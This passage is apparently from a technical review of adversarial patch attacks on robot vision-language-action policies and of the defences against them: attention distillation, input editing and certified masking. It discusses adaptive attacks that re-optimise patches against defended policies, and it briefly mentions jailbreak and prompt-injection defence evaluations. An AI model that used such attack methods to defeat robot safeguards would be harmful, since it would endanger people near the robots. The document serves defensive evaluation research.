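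Even a loss on every layer's attention map would miss some errors. Corrupted content can lie in directions that affect the choice of action but not later attention scores. Errors in content that arrives in the last layer can't show up in any attention map, because none is computed after that layer.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yin and Zhang report the two sums, so how much each part contributes to the gap remains an open question. A researcher could calculate both sums for every head by running the teacher on a clean image and the defended student on the patched version of the same image. If the value part turned out to be small, the anchoring would be working as intended, and the restored attention maps would be better evidence of restored behaviour. If it remained large in successful attempts, much of the difference would lie in directions that do not affect the action.

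## What happens to a robot when its attention or its input is altered

Changing a policy's attention or its input image and then watching the robot tests what attention does more directly than comparing heatmaps. Shi and colleagues blocked attention inside the network, Zhang, Xu and colleagues blurred parts of the image, and Zhu and colleagues painted over suspected patches while the robot worked. The figures below are the success rates these papers report, as percentages of attempts.

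### Attention knockouts in OpenVLA and π0.5

An attention knockout stops chosen positions from drawing on chosen tokens. Shi and colleagues add a mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

An entry of $M$ is 0 where attention is allowed and $-\infty$ where it is blocked, which gives a blocked token a weight of zero. The weights still sum to one, so those on the remaining tokens increase to make up the difference. If an action position gives 60 per cent of its attention to the image and 40 per cent to the prompt, blocking the image multiplies every prompt weight by 2.5.

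Shi and colleagues applied knockouts at two stages. In the first, the network processes the image and the prompt, and in the second it generates the action. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, out of 200 per suite, with the knockout applied in every layer.

| Policy | Blocked attention | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
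| OpenVLA | Action to image | 44.0 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA | Action to prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Prompt to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| π0.5 | Action to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Action to prompt | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | Between prompt and image | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Between prompt and image, and action to prompt | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

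π0.5 almost never succeeds without direct access to the image tokens while it generates actions. Under the same restriction, OpenVLA keeps 58 per cent of its normal success on Spatial, 44 per cent on Object and 21 per cent on Goal, but almost none on Long. OpenVLA must then be getting visual information through the prompt tokens, which attend to the image before the policy generates anything. When Shi and colleagues also blocked this indirect route, OpenVLA failed every attempt.

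The robot's remaining success after the knockout may slightly overstate how much image information reaches the actions through the prompt. Shi and colleagues define the blocked positions as the action tokens, but the last position of the prompt produces the first of the seven action tokens. If their knockout left out that prompt position, OpenVLA still computed the first number of each movement with direct access to the image.

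Attention distillation constrains only the direct route from image to action, but a patch can also capture the attention of the prompt's words, as Xu and colleagues' maps show for EDPA. Feature anchoring protects the prompt route too, since both routes start from the same image tokens. Retraining the encoder to repair action-to-image attention may also repair the words' attention. SARF and APFT recover most of OpenVLA's performance on LIBERO, so some combination of these effects seems to be enough there.

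In π0.5, information also takes an indirect route, but in the opposite direction, from the prompt through the image tokens. The image and prompt tokens attend to each other, so the image tokens already contain the instruction when the policy starts generating actions. Blocking the prompt at that point does little harm in three of the suites. On Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, blocking both routes for the instruction leaves 10.5 per cent success, about what a robot would achieve by always performing the same task. OpenVLA's image tokens come before the prompt and can't attend to it, so its action positions have to get the instruction from the prompt.

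Shi and colleagues also blocked attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In π0.5, blocking action-to-image attention around the most sensitive layer reduced success on Long to 4 per cent. OpenVLA was sensitive across wider ranges of layers, and it failed completely at several layers when they blocked the prompt or kept the image out of the first stage. If someone tried attention distillation on π0.5, a loss that missed the sensitive layers could leave the most important attention uncorrected.

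### Failures caused by the knockout itself

A policy can fail after a knockout because it lacks information, or because its internal state is unlike anything in its training. π0.5's results on Long include a clear case of the second. Blocking attention between the prompt and the image reduced success from 93.5 per cent to zero. Also blocking the action positions' access to the prompt raised success to 71.5 per cent, although the policy then had even less information. The first block had kept image information out of the prompt tokens, and their unfamiliar content probably misled the part of the policy that generates actions.

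The same problem could explain some of OpenVLA's zero success rates. When its prompt tokens can't attend to the image, the action positions still draw on those tokens as well as on the image directly, and the policy fails every attempt. This shows that OpenVLA can't work with such prompt tokens, but the direct route from the image may still carry enough information for the task.

Shi and colleagues answer part of this objection with controls. Blocking the instruction's tokens during generation lowered π0.5's average success by only 1.3 points, and blocking a newline lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4, so a knockout is not destructive in itself. But on Long, blocking two tokens with no meaning of their own, the marker that opens the text and the newline after it, lowered π0.5's success by 36 points, compared with 7.5 for blocking the whole instruction. Opening markers often serve as attention sinks,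 and when a sink is blocked, its large share of attention moves to tokens that normally receive little.

Shi and colleagues call the knockout a test of necessity and warn against equating the failures it causes with those caused by unfamiliar surroundings. They leave activation patching to future work. This method copies internal values from an undisturbed run into a disturbed one. Restoring the clean attention weights in a disturbed run would test attention capture directly, and a researcher could compare the recovery with that from restoring only the clean value vectors.

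### Hiding the target, the gripper and the arm

Shi and colleagues also used the simulator's record of where everything is to measure where the fine-tuned policies attend on Long. The robot and the task's objects received 59 per cent of OpenVLA's action-to-image attention and 63 per cent of π0.5's. OpenVLA's most attended square lay in this region at 96 per cent of steps, compared with 63 per cent for π0.5. Yet π0.5 succeeds far more often, so the location of the most attended square is a poor guide to which policy works better.

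Their third measure divides the number of squares that two sets share by the number in at least one of them. The overlap between the most attended tenth of the squares and the region containing the robot and objects was 0.20 for OpenVLA and 0.22 for π0.5. These values look low partly because the overlap can't reach 1 when the sets differ in size. A tenth of OpenVLA's 256 squares is about 26, so if the region covered 80 squares, the overlap could be at most 26/80, or about 0.33.

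If the teacher in SARF and APFT attends in the same way, about 41 per cent of the image attention that the student learns to copy goes to other parts of the scene. Shi and colleagues tested which parts the policies need by hiding regions of the image throughout each attempt. They filled each region with the background colour, which makes the object vanish, or with black, which leaves its outline. The table shows the fall in average success, in percentage points. Without masking, average success was 69.5 per cent for OpenVLA, 96.2 for OpenVLA-OFT and 86.6 for π0.5.

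| Hidden region | Fill | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | Background colour | 47.8 | 60.3 | 76.5 |
| Target object | Black | 16.3 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 52.3 | 3.1 | 52.9 |
| Gripper | Black | 8.7 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Whole robot | Background colour | 69.4 | 18.4 | 56.3 |
| Whole robot | Black | 66.0 | 8.8 | 14.5 |
| Background | Black | 30.0 | 27.1 | 25.3 |

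(The unmasked π0.5 succeeded on 75.0 per cent of attempts at Long here and on 93.5 per cent in the knockout experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

Making the gripper black does little harm to OpenVLA or π0.5, but making it invisible lowers each model's score by more than 50 points. Both seem to depend much more on the gripper's position than on its appearance. OpenVLA also depends on seeing the rest of the arm. Its score fell by 46.5 points when the arm was hidden and the gripper left visible, and it failed almost completely when both were hidden. OpenVLA therefore uses a larger area of the image than Zhang and colleagues' defence assumes, which is a few small regions, chiefly the gripper and the target. Its dependence on the arm also helps explain why VLA-Hijack, the attack that imitates the robot's arm, works so well.

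Each policy also lost 25 to 30 points when the background was blacked out, but less than 8 when it was turned into a coarse mosaic, which suggests that the policies use the rough layout of the scene. Some of the attention to the background that the student copies from the teacher is therefore probably useful. However, a black background is also unfamiliar to the policies, so the larger drop may exaggerate how much information they get from the background.

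OpenVLA still succeeded on 45 per cent of attempts in Goal, 37 per cent in Spatial, 5 per cent in Long and almost none in Object when the target object was invisible. It had probably learned where the object usually is. A defended policy can use the same knowledge when a patch covers the object, so success in that case would not show that it had recovered the hidden information.

The importance of the image also varies between benchmarks, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, found by blanking one input at a time. They replaced the image with zeros and measured the change in the action, $E_{\text{img}}$. Then they did the same with the robot's readings of its own position to get $E_{\text{prop}}$. The image's share of the combined effect is

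$$R_{\text{img}}=\frac{E_{\text{img}}}{E_{\text{img}}+E_{\text{prop}}}$$

For the policy X-VLA, this share was 29.6 per cent on LIBERO and 93.4 per cent in one part of SIMPLER, another simulated benchmark. A patch might therefore do less damage to X-VLA on LIBERO than elsewhere, making a visual defence look more successful than it is. The original OpenVLA receives no position readings, so this problem does not affect the SARF and APFT results.

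### Measuring influence by blurring parts of the image

Zhang, Xu and colleagues call their blurring measure the Interventional Significance Score. At a given moment, they run π0.5 on the original image to get the action $a^*$. They then run it on 100 copies with random blurring, in cells of a 7-by-7 grid, and record each new action $a_k$. The score of region $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{i,k})\,\|a_k-a^*\|_2^2$$

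where $N$ is the number of copies, $m_{i,k}$ is 1 if region $i$ stays sharp in copy $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $p$ is the probability that a region stays sharp. Only copies in which region $i$ is blurry add to its score, so $S_i$ estimates the average squared change in the action when that region is blurry.

A region's score includes the effects of blurring other regions at the same time. Suppose blurring a cup changes the action by a squared distance of 1 and blurring the wall changes nothing. With $p=0.3$, the value in the main experiments, the cup scores 1 and the wall scores 0.7, because 70 per cent of the copies with a blurry wall also have a blurry cup. The ranking is correct, but the irrelevant wall still gets a high score. This makes any two maps look more alike, which may be one reason the score maps barely changed when Zhang, Xu and colleagues added noise to irrelevant regions.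 The score maps with and without noise had a cosine similarity of 0.995, compared with 0.959 for attention maps.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio uses only the ranking. It is the share of the top-scoring regions that are nuisances, such as walls, reflections or distractors. The simulator labels each part of the image as the robot, something the task requires (its objects and supporting surfaces), or a nuisance.

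When Zhang, Xu and colleagues altered irrelevant parts of the image, the Interventional Significance Score tracked changes in π0.5's actions better than attention maps did. They made the maps from the last layer of the image encoder by adding up the attention that each image token receives from the others. At that layer, the network has not yet combined the image with the instruction or begun to compute an action. The result is therefore weak evidence about the attention that SARF and APFT train, and no one has yet made the same comparison with action-to-image attention.

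Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the ratio predicts generalisation by fine-tuning π0.5 on 18 tasks and testing it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded on 59.1 per cent of attempts at the familiar tasks and 24.0 per cent at the new ones. The correlation between the ratio and success was −0.77, so differences in the ratio account for about 59 per cent of the variation in success. Their graph has 205 points, one for each combination of task and random seed, but these are not independent because the five seeds test the same policy on the same tasks. Treating the 41 tasks as the independent observations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of roughly −0.61 to −0.87.

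The correlation is strong, but it comes from comparing different tasks. If unfamiliar scenes raised the ratio and also lowered success, pooling familiar and new tasks would produce some correlation even if neither effect caused the other. Difficulty also varies for reasons unrelated to the background. π0.5 never succeeded at three of its familiar tasks, all of which demand precision (placing a ring on a peg, cups on a holder and shapes in a sorter), but it removed a USB stick from a computer on 98.4 per cent of attempts without having trained on that task. A stronger test would compare failed and successful attempts at the same task.

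The score could also test an attention-based defence without attention maps. A researcher would blur the patch in the robot's view and measure how much the defended policy's action changes. A small change would show that the patch has little influence by any route, including through the prompt. The measurement is too slow to use while the robot is moving, since 100 copies took 5.18 seconds per decision, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary decision.

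### Editing the image while the robot works

RECLAIM, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, leaves the policy's weights unchanged and edits the image before the policy receives it. It first looks for regions of the image that persistently attract attention. The arm and gripper also attract persistent attention, so RECLAIM uses the robot's joint readings to calculate where they should appear and discounts attention there. It then tries up to nine kinds of edit on each suspicious region, such as greying it, blurring it or filling it in from the surroundings.

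To choose an edit, RECLAIM compares the share of attention on the region before the edit, $m_0$, with the share afterwards, $m_c$. It also measures how much the edit reduces the policy's uncertainty about its next action, $\Delta H_c$. The edit's total score is essentially

$$J_c=\frac{m_0-m_c}{m_0}+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H_c}{s_H+|\Delta H_c|}$$

where $s_H$ is a scale based on ordinary variation. If the region's share of attention falls from 0.40 to 0.08, the first part is 0.8, while the second can never exceed 0.3. A fall in attention therefore counts most. Before accepting an edit, RECLAIM also checks that a different kind of edit to the same region leaves a similar distribution of attention over the rest of the image. It makes a full decision every 20 steps and remembers recent edits in between.

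RECLAIM uses attention from a summary token in the image encoder for these calculations, so it also does not use the action-to-image attention that SARF and APFT use. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in per cent. The last three values in each Long column are calculated from the published averages.

| Condition | All suites, undefended | All suites, RECLAIM | Long, undefended | Long, RECLAIM |
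|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Grey square | 67.9 | 59.2 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Shuffled pixels | 69.6 | 61.3 | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| EDPA | 3.3 | 53.8 | 3.3 | 43.3 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| UPA | 8.8 | 38.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

RECLAIM restored about three quarters of OpenVLA's normal success under three of the attacks and just over half under UPA. SARF and APFT did better under UADA, with success rates of about 73 and 75 per cent, but they were tested with different patches, placements and versions of the policy. On NORA, a policy that UADA harms less, RECLAIM raised success under attack only from 37.1 to 40.1 per cent.

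On Long, the defence does the most harm when there is no attack. The drop without a patch is only 4 attempts out of 20, but the grey square and the shuffled pixels show drops of 25 points with 60 attempts each. RECLAIM succeeded more often on Long under UADA, EDPA and UPA-RFAS than with a harmless square in view, probably because a real attack draws attention, which guides the edits to the patch. The overlap between the edits and the patch, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.51 under UADA but only 0.01 to 0.02 with the harmless squares. With those squares, RECLAIM mostly edited other parts of the scene, which may have contained something the task required.

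Decisions took 549 milliseconds on average, 2.07 times as long as without the defence, and the delay was uneven. Ordinary steps took about 263 milliseconds, but each full decision took about 5.9 seconds. A simulator can wait for the next action, while a real robot would have to pause for nearly six seconds after every 20 steps or keep moving on old information.

Zhu and colleagues also tested RECLAIM without the correction for the robot's own position. Comparing the two versions shows how a change in patch attention relates to a change in success. The table gives percentages under UADA. The first row is the average fall in attention to the patch at the moments when RECLAIM chose an edit.

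| Measure | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in attention to the patch | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Success, all suites | 52.9 | 50.4 |
| Success, Goal | 65.0 | 53.3 |

The full method removed more attention from the patch, but it succeeded in only 6 more attempts out of 240, which could easily be chance. It succeeded 7 more times out of 60 on Goal and one time fewer across the other three suites combined. The comparison is weak evidence that a larger fall in patch attention brings more success. It is also a narrow test, because both versions removed most of the attention.

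Painting over a patch removes both its content and the attention it draws, so RECLAIM can't separate their effects. Across RECLAIM's variants, success rose roughly in line with how well the edits covered the patch. Without memory of earlier edits, for example, the overlap between the edits and the patch fell to 0.17 and the success rate to 4.2 per cent. The results show that an encoder's attention can help to find a patch, and that removing the patch from the image helps the robot.

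### Attention in successful and failed attempts

A few studies compare attention in successful and failed attempts. The clearest result comes from Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, who looked for attention heads in π0.5 that follow the object the robot is about to reach. They chose one head by its average attention to the right object in four attempts. Only a small subset of heads gave a strong signal, so averaging over all heads could hide it.

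In 80 attempts at long tasks, 44 of them successful, early attention from this head to the target object separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89. If one success and one failure are picked at random, there is an 89 per cent chance that the success had more attention on the target. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval is wide, about 0.82 to 0.96. For attention to the destination, where the object has to go, the AUC was 0.55, barely better than chance (0.5).

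Park and colleagues did not choose the head for its ability to predict success, so the choice of head is unlikely to explain the high AUC. They also measured its attention early, which reduces the risk that a failure already under way caused the difference. Still, an object that is hard to recognise could lead to both weak attention and a failed grasp. Park and colleagues did not change the head's attention to see whether success followed, and none of these attempts involved an adversarial patch.

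In *DTP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured attention and then intervened. In three policies, significantly more attention fell on irrelevant regions in failed attempts than in successful ones. "Irrelevant" here means the parts of the image with the weakest links to the prompt, so a useful region that the prompt doesn't mention would also count as irrelevant.

The intervention removes an image token from the irrelevant area if its attention exceeds a set multiple of the highest attention in the relevant area. On four simulated tasks with the WidowX robot arm, this raised success from 29.2 to 37.5 per cent for SpatialVLA, from 6.2 to 11.5 for Nora and from 68.7 to 74.0 for UniVLA. Each rate appears to come from 96 attempts, so the gains are small, at 8, 5 and 5 more successes. On LIBERO, Nora's average success also rose slightly, from 81.1 to 83.8 per cent, with most of the gain on the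 Long suite. Removing a token also removes its content, so these results don't isolate the effect of attention.

*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. It compares five successful attempts with five failures at each of seven unfamiliar angles. At every angle, the action positions in the failures attended less to the pose that the policy predicted for the end of its current chunk of actions. If attention and success were unrelated, all seven differences would go in this direction about once in 128 times. The study also used other attention measures, which raises the odds of finding such a pattern by chance.

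In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, extra objects on the table made π0.5 fail far more often, even though its attention overlapped with the relevant regions almost as much as before. Attention may therefore help distinguish good attempts from bad ones under fixed conditions without indicating how much a new disturbance will harm performance.

Much of the research on predicting robot failures uses the network's internal features instead of its attention weights. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) breaks these features into interpretable components and looks for those most strongly associated with success or failure. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) attaches a small network to a frozen policy and trains it on attempts from all four LIBERO suites to estimate the probability of failure. The small network's first layer combines the policy's token features using newly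 trained attention instead of the policy's own. A detector that uses features can respond to corrupted content even when the attention map is unchanged.

The evidence for SARF and APFT includes heatmaps and ablations but no measurements that link attention to success in individual attempts. A researcher could make such measurements in the simulator by rendering the scene again without the patch at each step, running the teacher on that image, and recording how far the defended student's attention is from the teacher's. Failures and successes should be compared within a single task. Suppose the average distance is 0.05 nats on Spatial, where 15 per cent of attempts fail, and 0.10 on Long, where 50 per cent fail. Pooling the suites would then produce a correlation even if attention had nothing to do with failure in either. Ideally, the comparison would also use only the first part of each attempt,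 because an arm that has already gone wrong produces unfamiliar images, which could themselves disturb attention.

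## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

A failure rate under attack depends on which patches the experimenters tried. An attacker with a copy of the defended policy can optimise a new patch against it instead of reusing one made for the original. This adaptive attack tests whether training removed the weakness or only made the old patches ineffective.

If $F(\delta)$ is the defended policy's true failure rate under patch $\delta$, and $\hat\delta$ is the patch that an experiment found, then

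$$F(\hat\delta)\le\max_{\delta}F(\delta)$$

SARF's failure rate of 28.6 per cent under AGSD and APFT's 25.9 per cent under VASA were measured with the patches those attacks found. They estimate a lower limit on the failure rate that the worst patch of that size could cause, because a better search could find a more damaging one.

### Why surviving an attack can mislead

Patches made on the undefended policy are a weak test of a defence because they were optimised for that policy. Lu and colleagues note in the UPA-RFAS paper that patches lose much of their effect on fine-tuned variants of a policy, so evaluations can overestimate how secure the policy is. A policy trained with SARF is a fine-tuned variant, so old patches may work less well on it for that reason alone. EDPA patches made on the base OpenVLA did less harm to the version fine-tuned for LIBERO, even though that fine-tuning was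 not designed as a defence.

Gradient masking can make even a new patch fail when the policy is still vulnerable. Most attacks use gradients to work out how changing each pixel would affect their objective. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the policy receives the image. Changing a pixel from 102 to 103 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't tell how to change the pixel. Harmful patches still exist, and an attacker could find them by another method.

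Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences of image classifiers from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences, although their designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be carefully fitted to the defence. Rerunning an existing attack on the defended model is therefore only a first step.

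Recent evaluations of language models have found the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) evaluates 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). It reports that human attackers often did better than automated ones. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the attacks in that evaluation succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and another group bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences it tested.

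These attacks use text, so their success rates don't predict how a robot policy would perform against a printed pattern. Patch attacks are easier to test in one respect, because the attacker's limits are clear and optimisation works well on images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is closer to the robot case because it tests attacks on AI agents that read web pages from screenshots. It refines the attack separately for each defence, over up to ten rounds of feedback, and compares the result with a non-adaptive attack. The SARF and APFT papers do not publish that comparison for their own patches, so a reader can't tell how much the attacker gained from knowing the defence.

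### Which SARF and APFT tests were adaptive

Both papers run an adaptive test in simulation, using the group's own attention-targeted patch. Zhang and colleagues optimised AGSD again on the frozen SARF policy, with the same objective as before. Yin and Zhang did the same with VASA, using gradients from the APFT-trained encoder. The table lists what each paper reports about the patches used against the defended policy.

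| Test | SARF | APFT |
|---|---|---|
| AGSD or VASA, simulation | Re-optimised | Re-optimised |
| UADA and UPA, simulation | Not stated | Not stated |
| EDPA, simulation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Printed patch, PiPER arm | Same patch for every policy | Re-optimisation not stated |

Yin and Zhang mention re-optimisation only for VASA when they describe their experiments. Their threat model, however, assumes an attacker with gradient access to the policy and the defence, and this assumption could be read as covering every attack in the paper.

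If the UADA patches were made before SARF changed the encoder's weights, SARF's failure rate of 26.8 per cent under UADA is weaker evidence that it resists attacks on actions. Old patches are unlikely to fully explain that rate, because EDPA fine-tuning also changed the encoder's weights and the resulting model still failed on 78.3 per cent of attempts under UADA. This comparison is fair only if the patches were equally out of date for both defences.

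Using one printed patch for every policy on the PiPER arm makes the comparison between defences fair, but it also means that SARF's 65.0 per cent success rate is for an attacker who had not adapted to SARF. The attention heatmaps are similarly limited, because both papers describe them as showing the defended policy's attention under the same patch that had captured the original policy's attention. The maps are therefore evidence that the defence restores attention under a familiar patch, and neither paper identifies a map made with a re-optimised patch.

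The results allow a rough check on whether the attacker's search failed, because an attacker who can use the defended model's gradients should do at least as much harm as one who can't. Under SARF, re-optimised AGSD was the most damaging patch in all four suites, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Under APFT, re-optimised VASA did slightly more harm than EDPA on Spatial and Long and slightly less on Object and Goal, with averages of 25.9 and 25.7 per cent. Each of these gaps is smaller than the combined margin of error of the two rates, so chance could explain any one of them. If the EDPA patches were not re-optimised, full knowledge of APFT gave the attacker almost no advantage, either because APFT left very little to exploit or because the search failed to find it.

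A search for attention could miss it because the softmax gives a weak signal when a patch receives little attention. If one patch token holds a share $p$ of a head's attention, the share changes with the token's score at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{ds}=p(1-p)$$

This is about 0.056 when $p$ is 0.06, but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. A defence that pushes attention on the patch close to zero also flattens the attack's attention objective, even if another pattern could still capture attention. AGSD and VASA also have feature objectives, which may give the search a stronger signal.

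Varying the patch size would provide another check on the attack. Yin and Zhang did this for the undefended OpenVLA, which failed on 70 to 80 per cent of attempts with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image and on all of them at 5 per cent. They did not publish equivalent results for APFT. The defended policy must also fail once a patch hides enough of the scene. If re-optimised patches did no more harm than plain grey ones at every size, the attack would be suspect.

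Even so, SARF and APFT have had a harder test than many defences. In both cases the defended policy is an ordinary network with new encoder weights, so the defence adds no step, such as rounding, that would block gradients. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on pre-generated patches and do not report an attack optimised against it. RECLAIM chooses among several kinds of edit, and the choice can jump as the image changes, so a simple gradient attack could fail because of gradient masking alone. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* describes similar gaps in tests of defences for web agents.

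### An attack on the action itself

The re-optimised attacks still target the quantities that training held fixed. AGSD and VASA try to shift attention and image features, which attention distillation and feature anchoring train the student to keep stable. APFT trains on VASA patches, so its adaptive test uses the kind of attack it was trained on. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training, which also trains a model on attacked inputs, remains robust in tests, but that this robustness does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

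Suppose an attacker could use either of two patches against a defended policy. The first draws 20 per cent of the attention and moves the gripper's next position by 1 millimetre. The second draws 3 per cent but corrupts the content of nearby tokens, and moves the gripper's next position by 30 millimetres. If the experimenters searched for the patch that draws the most attention, they would choose the first and conclude that the defence works. They would find the second if they searched instead for the patch that most changes the action.

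A fuller evaluation would include an attack optimised against the defended policy to change the robot's actions directly, regardless of its effect on attention. UADA already has this objective, so the experimenters could start by repeating that test and stating that the patches are new. They should first confirm that the attack, with the same effort, still defeats the undefended policy, and then record the defended policy's attention during the test. If the robot failed while its attention stayed on the gripper and the target, preserving attention would not be enough to preserve behaviour. If the robot kept working, that would be much stronger evidence for the defence than resistance to AGSD or VASA. An action-based attack could also exploit the indirect route through the prompt, which attention distillation does not constrain.

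Yin and Zhang also expect adaptive attackers to try patches that imitate objects mentioned in the instruction, or that act on early visual features. They leave tests of anchoring against these attacks to future research. Imitation patches are hard to defend against because a patch that looks like a cup may attract attention for the same reason a real cup does. A student that copied the teacher perfectly on clean images might still attend to the imitation.

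An attacker may also try to make the robot take a specific action rather than just make it fail. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* does this with natural-looking patches. Testing against such an attack would require measuring how close the robot comes to the attacker's chosen action, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

On the real arm, the equivalent test would require optimising and printing a new patch for each defended policy. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks by third parties to future work. The code is not public, so outside testers would first have to reproduce the defended policy.

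### Certified patch defences

A certified defence replaces the search for the worst patch with a proof that covers every patch up to a certain size. PatchGuard, an early example for image classifiers, uses small receptive fields, so each feature depends on only a small part of the image and a small patch can corrupt only a few features. It masks out suspicious features before choosing a label. OpenVLA's encoders mix information across the whole image, so this design would not fit them without major changes.

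PatchCleanser masks the input image instead, so it works with any image classifier. Later methods reduced the number of masks (CertMask), let users trade robustness against accuracy and speed (PatchCURE), or handled images with several labels (PatchDEMUX). Their guarantees are for labels, which either match or don't, whereas two robot movements can differ by a millimetre and both be correct.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, carried the masking approach over to robot policies. (Five of them, including Hui Lu and Yi Yu, also worked on the UPA-RFAS attack.) CertVLA uses a fixed set of square masks, spaced so that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size. With masks $M$ pixels wide whose positions are $s$ pixels apart, the largest patch it can certify has a width of

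$$P\le M-s+1$$

The program doesn't know which mask covers the patch. It hides one region with mask $i$ and computes an action $A_i$, then adds each second mask $j$ in turn and computes $A_{i,j}$. It accepts $A_i$ only if

$$\max_j\frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon}\le\tau$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two actions, $Q_{i,j}$ is the usual distance for the same pair of masks on clean images, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. If $A_i$ fails, the program tries another first mask.

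Suppose an action is a single number. With the first mask the policy outputs 0.30, and with three second masks it outputs 0.28, 0.31 and 0.35. If the usual difference is 0.05 for each pair and $\tau$ is 1.2, the permitted distance is 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06, and all three outputs are within that distance of 0.30. One of the second masks must have covered the patch, so the accepted action, 0.30, is within 0.06 of an action that the patch could not have influenced. The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, the attacker's method or the policy's attention.

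This proves that the action is consistent with a patch-free one, which is weaker than proving that the robot completes its task. Lu, Peng and colleagues can guarantee success only by assuming that every run of sufficiently consistent actions succeeds. They therefore report two rates in simulation. "Success" counts every completed task, and "certified success" counts only those in which every decision passed the test. The table shows average percentages over the four LIBERO suites under patch attacks.

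| Policy | Success | Certified success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 |

These results are not directly comparable with those of SARF and APFT. CertVLA's OpenVLA succeeds more often under attack than the standard version does on clean images (about 77 per cent), so the extra fine-tuning must have improved the policy in other ways too.

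The certified rates are also higher than expected from the calibration. Lu, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance $\tau$ near the median score of clean calibration episodes, so about half of similar clean episodes should pass. But OpenVLA-OFT was certified and successful on 94 per cent of attacked episodes. The test episodes may have differed from the calibration episodes, or many calibration scores may have been tied. The proof holds for any value of $\tau$, but a larger value makes the certificate easier to obtain and less informative.

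On a real PiPER arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both a patch and CertVLA. Only 3 of those 6 successes were certified. The improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be chance.

The guarantee applies only to a patch that fits inside the certified square in every camera view. In one set of simulated tests, the square was 38 pixels wide, or 2.9 per cent of the area of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The patches in the SARF experiments covered 5 per cent, or about 50 pixels square, and a patch of that size rotated by 30 degrees needs a square 68 pixels wide. A patch also looks larger as a wrist camera approaches it. Certifying a larger area requires larger masks, which hide more of the scene, or more closely spaced ones, which take longer to check. Success and certified success both fell as the certified area grew.

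Even when the first candidate passes, a set of 64 masks requires about 65 runs of the policy. OpenVLA takes 167 milliseconds per run, so running them one after another would take about 11 seconds per movement. Processing several images together would shorten this, and policies that output many movements at once need fewer decisions. SARF and APFT add no delay, but their protection has only experimental support.

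The two approaches might work together. Certification needs a policy that acts almost the same when part of the image is missing. Training with SARF or APFT might make more decisions pass CertVLA's test, because both reduced the failures caused by random patterns, some of which probably covered useful objects. Yin and Zhang call for combining attention protection with stronger guarantees, but neither group has tested this combination.
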